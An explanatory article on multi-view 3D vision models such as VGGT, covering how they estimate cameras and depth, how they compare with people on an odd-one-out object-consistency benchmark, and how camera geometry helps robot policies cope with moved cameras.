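Multi-view models learn from information that Ruan and colleagues' classifier never received. They take several images of one scene and predict each camera's position and the distance to the surface at every pixel. Training compares these predictions with the true values and uses no object labels. In 2026, one of these models matched human accuracy at telling objects apart across changes of view, on a test where ordinary image networks had done much worse.

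### What a second image adds

The image of the bent wire at 0 degrees does not fix the depth of its middle bead, but a second image can. If the viewer knows that the wire has turned by an angle t, and knows which bead is which in the new image, the formula for rotation gives each bead's depth as

z = (x′ − x cos t) / sin t.

The middle bead moves from 0 to 0.87 when the wire turns by 60 degrees, so its depth is 0.87 / 0.87 = 1.

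In practice, the viewer must first match points across the images, which is easy for beads at different heights and hard for points on a plain grey sofa. The viewer also rarely knows the angle between views. Two images of three beads then give three equations with four unknowns, the three depths and the angle. A third image adds three equations and only one unknown, a second angle, which can be enough to determine the depths and angles. Perspective, which the formula ignores, provides more information.

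Engineers have long solved this problem with structure from motion, in which a program matches points between photographs and then adjusts its estimates of the points and cameras until they fit the photographs.

### From images to cameras and depth

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, replaced most of this procedure with a single pass through a large network. VGGT, short for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, accepts anything from one image to a few hundred and works in three steps:

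1. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The program adds one more list per image, the camera token, which will collect information about the camera.
2. The lists pass through 24 pairs of layers. The first layer of each pair relates the patches within each image to one another, and the second relates the patches of all the images.
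3. The final layers turn each camera token into nine numbers, which are four for the camera's direction, three for its position and two for its field of view. They turn the patches into a depth for every pixel and a confidence in that depth.

VGGT also predicts the three-dimensional position of the surface at each pixel, measured from the first camera. So the corner of a table should get the same coordinates in every image that shows it.

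At each training step, VGGT received 2 to 24 images of one scene. The scenes came from 17 datasets, including room scans, videos of single objects and computer-generated worlds. The correct answers came from depth sensors, the software that rendered the artificial scenes, and structure from motion. VGGT has about 1.2 billion weights and almost no built-in geometry, so it had to learn from these answers how images relate to space.

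The confidence comes from the way training scores each depth. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the loss for one pixel is

loss = c × e − α ln c,

where e is the error in the predicted depth, c is the confidence and α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more expensive, while low confidence costs something by itself. For an expected error e, the loss is lowest when c = α / e. If α is 0.2, the best confidence is 2 for an expected error of 0.1, and 0.5 for an expected error of 0.4. A trained network therefore gives high confidence to pixels whose depth it can usually get right.

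On a video collection it had not trained on, VGGT located the cameras for ten images in about 0.2 seconds and scored 85.3 out of 100. The best earlier method took about 10 seconds and scored 78.9. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT's reconstructions get worse when the input images are strongly rotated. A successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), outputs only cameras and depths.

### Matching points across images

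VGGT seems to have learned to match points, although nothing in its design forces it to. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked for a rule that relates any two photographs of a scene. A point in one photograph could lie at any distance along the camera's line of sight. That line of sight appears as a line in the second photograph, and the matching point must lie on it.

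The researchers trained small networks to work out this rule from the activity in each of VGGT's layers. The small networks succeeded from about layers 12 to 14 onwards. Between roughly layers 10 and 16, some parts of VGGT also linked patches in one image to the correct patches in the other. The researchers switched off such links and found that the geometric information depended on them.

VGGT also relies on what scenes usually look like. When part of an object was hidden, the model still inferred matches that the images gave no evidence for. This makes it more robust than structure from motion, but it could lead to false matches between things that look alike. *Long-tail Internet photo reconstruction* (2026) shows such errors in π³, a similar multi-view model, which merged similar-looking sides of one building into a single structure. Extra training on suitable photographs corrected the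 examples shown. A model with this weakness could also mistake two similar chairs for one.

### The odd-one-out benchmark

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this kind of confusion, with more than 2,000 odd-one-out sets. Each set has two views of one object and an image of another. Some sets contain colour photographs of everyday things or of invented creatures called greebles. Others contain grey objects on unrelated backgrounds, household objects without surface texture, or abstract shapes generated by a program. In the household sets, both objects always belong to the same category, such as lamps.

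More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials, and their rescaled accuracy averaged 0.78. The largest version of DINOv2 reached 0.44, even with the help of a linear read-out trained on other sets from the same condition. The versions of CLIP scored between 0.23 and 0.33. MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored no better than guessing. The largest DINOv2 has 13 times as many weights as the smallest one tested but scored only about 11 points higher.

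The gap varied across conditions. DINOv2 came close to human performance on animals and planes with unrelated backgrounds and on the least similar abstract shapes. It fell to chance on several conditions with very similar objects. People also took longer on the sets where DINOv2 did badly.

### Reading a choice from the model's confidence

In 2026 Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT on the benchmark, although it had not learned to compare objects or choose between images. They ran it on each of the three possible pairs of images in a set and averaged its confidence about depth over the pixels. This confidence should be higher when both images show the same object, because the network can match more points between them.

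Suppose the average confidence is 8 for the two views of one chair, 5 for the first view paired with another chair, and 4 for the second view paired with that other chair. Averaged over its two pairs, the first view scores 6.5, the second view 6, and the other chair 4.5. The program picks the image with the lowest average, which is the other chair. With three images, this always gives the same answer as choosing the image left out of the pair with the highest confidence.

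The researchers compared the models with people in 21 conditions, using about 25,000 trials by more than 300 people. The table gives the average rescaled accuracy and the equivalent percentage of correct answers when there are three images to choose from.

| | Rescaled accuracy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89 |
| People | 78.9% | 86 |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 52 |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 1 point worse than people to about 9 points better, so VGGT at least roughly matched people in these conditions. It did so for both abstract shapes and everyday objects.

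VGGT's confidence also predicted which sets people would find hard. The researchers subtracted the average confidence of the two mismatched pairs from that of the matching pair, which gives 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 for the chairs. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People's accuracy averaged 63.0% in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Margin and human accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 across the groups. Averaging many trials in each group removes most of the random variation, so the correlation for single trials must be lower.

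Bonnen and colleagues compared people's reaction times with the layer after which VGGT's features always gave the right answer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer. When the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation was only 0.16, so the number of layers explains little about people's timing beyond the difficulty of the set. They acknowledge that people, who move their eyes from image to image, may solve the task differently.

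Their pictures of VGGT's attention suggest how it does so. In the middle layers, attention links a point on one view of a chair to the same part of the chair in the other view, while the point's links to a different chair are scattered. The researchers chose these points by hand, but the pictures agree with Bratulić and colleagues' measurements, which show matching in the same layers.

### How much of the gain comes from multi-view training

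Comparing VGGT with DINOv2, which supplies its first stage, does not isolate the effect of learning from several views, because the models also processed the images differently. VGGT received both images at once and could relate their parts, while DINOv2 processed each image separately and the researchers then compared the two summary codes. A method that matched DINOv2's patches one by one might have done better.

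DINOv2-Large scored 40% with the fitted read-out in the 2024 study, compared with 28.5% here. The choice of conditions may explain some of this difference. The benchmark originally had 25 conditions, and the 21 used in 2026 appear to omit the four with unrelated backgrounds, including the two on which DINOv2 had come close to human performance. Those four might be unusually hard for VGGT. Its training images of one scene normally share a background, so it may treat two views of a plane in front of different mountains as two scenes. Even at 40%, DINOv2 would be far behind VGGT.

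None of three other multi-view models matched people on the same test. Training on several views is therefore not enough by itself, unless the method of reading out the models' answers was at fault. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, give a reason to suspect the read-out. They tested VGGT and π³, one of those three models, on 903 difficult pairs of images, such as aerial and ground views of the same gate. Both models badly misplaced the cameras on about 35% of the pairs.

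For a randomly chosen failed pair and successful pair, VGGT's confidence is lower for the failed pair 80% of the time and π³'s only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. A linear read-out from the late layers did much better, at 94% for VGGT and 92% for π³. Both models, especially π³, may therefore contain information about whether two images fit together that their confidence does not reflect, so the odd-one-out test may have underestimated them. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) likewise uses the attention or the features in VGGT's last layer to reject images that do not belong to a scene.

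Earlier work suggests that multi-view training itself helps. *Approaching human 3D shape perception* (2023) reports that even conventional networks came much closer to people's choices when they learned from several views of each object, though they still fell short of people on new object categories. VGGT's main advance on that result is its success with the abstract shapes.

Bonnen and colleagues argue that VGGT learns from signals like those available to people, who get depth from two eyes and sense their own movement. They note that the resemblance is imperfect. VGGT's training supplied exact depths and placed every camera in one shared set of coordinates, and infants receive neither. Chicks show that an animal can learn with less information. They saw their object on a flat screen, so the difference between their two eyes' images could not have revealed its shape.

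### Recognising an object that is no longer in view

The odd-one-out task leaves out much of what recognition usually requires. People and models don't have to name the objects, and they don't have to remember them because all three images stay available. A memory test would show an object from a few angles, remove those images, and later show a new view of it beside a similar lure. Newborn chicks faced this kind of test, with the lure shown from the familiar angle.

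VGGT retains no information from one set of images to the next. A program could still use it to recognise objects by storing photographs of every known object and running VGGT on the new picture paired with each photograph. The program would then be a recogniser with stored views and a very powerful way of comparing them, but its computing time would grow with the number of objects. With three photographs of each of 1,000 objects, one new picture would need 3,000 runs. Wang and colleagues report about 0.05 seconds for the main part of the network on two images, so recognising one object would take around two and a half minutes on one fast chip.

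An approach that needs less computation is to process the known views once, store the code for each patch, and compare the patches of a new picture with these stored codes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tested seven image networks with this method, without any further training. The pictures came from videos of 15 kinds of real objects, including sofas, sinks and toy cats, at angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Each stored patch was labeled with the kind of object it showed or as background. Each new patch then received its label by a vote among the 30 stored patches most similar to it.

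The result is a map of which pixels belong to which kind of object. The score is the area where this map and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. If each region contains 80 pixels and 60 of them coincide, the score is 60 / 100, or 0.6. The table shows average scores when the memory held views from four angles, from both ends of the range, or from one end only. The test views always came from angles that were not in the memory.

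| Network | Views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Views at 0° and 90° | View at 0° only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DINO | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| TIPS | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Given only the 0-degree view, every network got worse as the angle widened, with the largest drop between 15 and 30 degrees. DINOv3 and DINOv2 lost little, although neither had trained on labelled viewpoints. TIPS, which learned from images with text, lost almost a third of its score.

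DINOv2's steadiness here is compatible with its poor result on the odd-one-out benchmark because the tasks differ. The memory contained labels for kinds of object, so a patch from a toy cat could get the right label by matching any toy cat. The networks did not have to distinguish very similar individuals. Real objects also keep their colours and textures as the camera moves, while many objects in the benchmark had none. The score also includes the background, which all the networks identified well. The study shows that stored patches can support the recognition of categories over a quarter-turn. Testing memory for individual objects would require the same memory with one label for each object, and lures as similar as those in the benchmark.

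### Robots whose cameras move

A changed viewpoint is a practical problem for robots. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. These models learn mostly by copying recorded demonstrations, unlike the simulated animals in the chick experiments, which learned from rewards. If someone moves the camera after training, every object shifts in the image, but the correct arm movement stays the same.

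In principle, knowing the camera's position and the depth at each pixel removes the problem. The place of a surface point in the robot's own coordinates is

p = o + d × r,

where o is the camera's position, r is the direction in which the pixel points and d is the distance along it. When the camera moves, o, d and r all change, but p does not.

*G3VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of information to π0, an existing vision-language-action model. Extra layers use each camera's position and viewing directions to relate the pictures from different cameras. During training, an additional output had to predict the viewing direction and depth of each pixel. The correct values can come from a simulator. Without one, the researchers used predictions from π³X, a multi-view model, and kept only the pixels for which its confidence passed a threshold. The robot doesn't use this output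 after training, but it still needs the positions of its cameras.

The main test of new viewpoints used simulated table-top tasks. The researchers re-rendered 500 demonstrations, each from one of 16 camera positions, and trained π0 on them with and without the additions, using π³X for the geometric answers. They then tested both versions from those 16 positions and 8 new ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

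| Camera position | π0 | π0 with G3VLA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trained positions, average | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| 8 new positions, average | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| New: far to the left | 78.4 | 89.4 |
| New: far to the right | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| New: high | 88.5 | 93.7 |
| New: low | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| New: close | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| New: distant | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| New: right, high and close | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| New: left, low and distant | 68.3 | 78.3 |

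The additions helped at every new camera position, and the average drop in performance caused by moving the camera shrank from 5.5 points to 2.1. The unmodified π0 did fairly well at most new positions, probably because its training data already included views from 16 camera positions. The comparison therefore does not show how badly a policy trained with one fixed camera would fail.

The gain depended on correct information about the cameras, not on geometric supervision alone. Averaged over four standard sets of simulated tasks, one of which the researchers had adapted for the camera test, π0 succeeded 84.6% of the time and G3VLA 87.0%. G3VLA's success fell to 79.2% when it was given random camera positions during testing. When it was also trained with random positions, it reached 83.8%, slightly below the unmodified π0, even though it had the same extra layers and depth targets as the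 version that reached 87.0%. Removing either of the two ways of feeding in camera information lowered success by 1 to 2 percentage points. Peng and colleagues did not report a version with the depth targets and neither of these inputs, which would have isolated the effect of the supervision.

Tests on a real two-armed robot were much smaller, with 12 attempts from new camera positions for each task and model. When the robot had to stack containers and pour out nuts, the fully trained π0 scored 75.0% without the additions and 87.5% with them. When it had to move a test tube between holders, it succeeded on 7 of 12 attempts with or without the additions.
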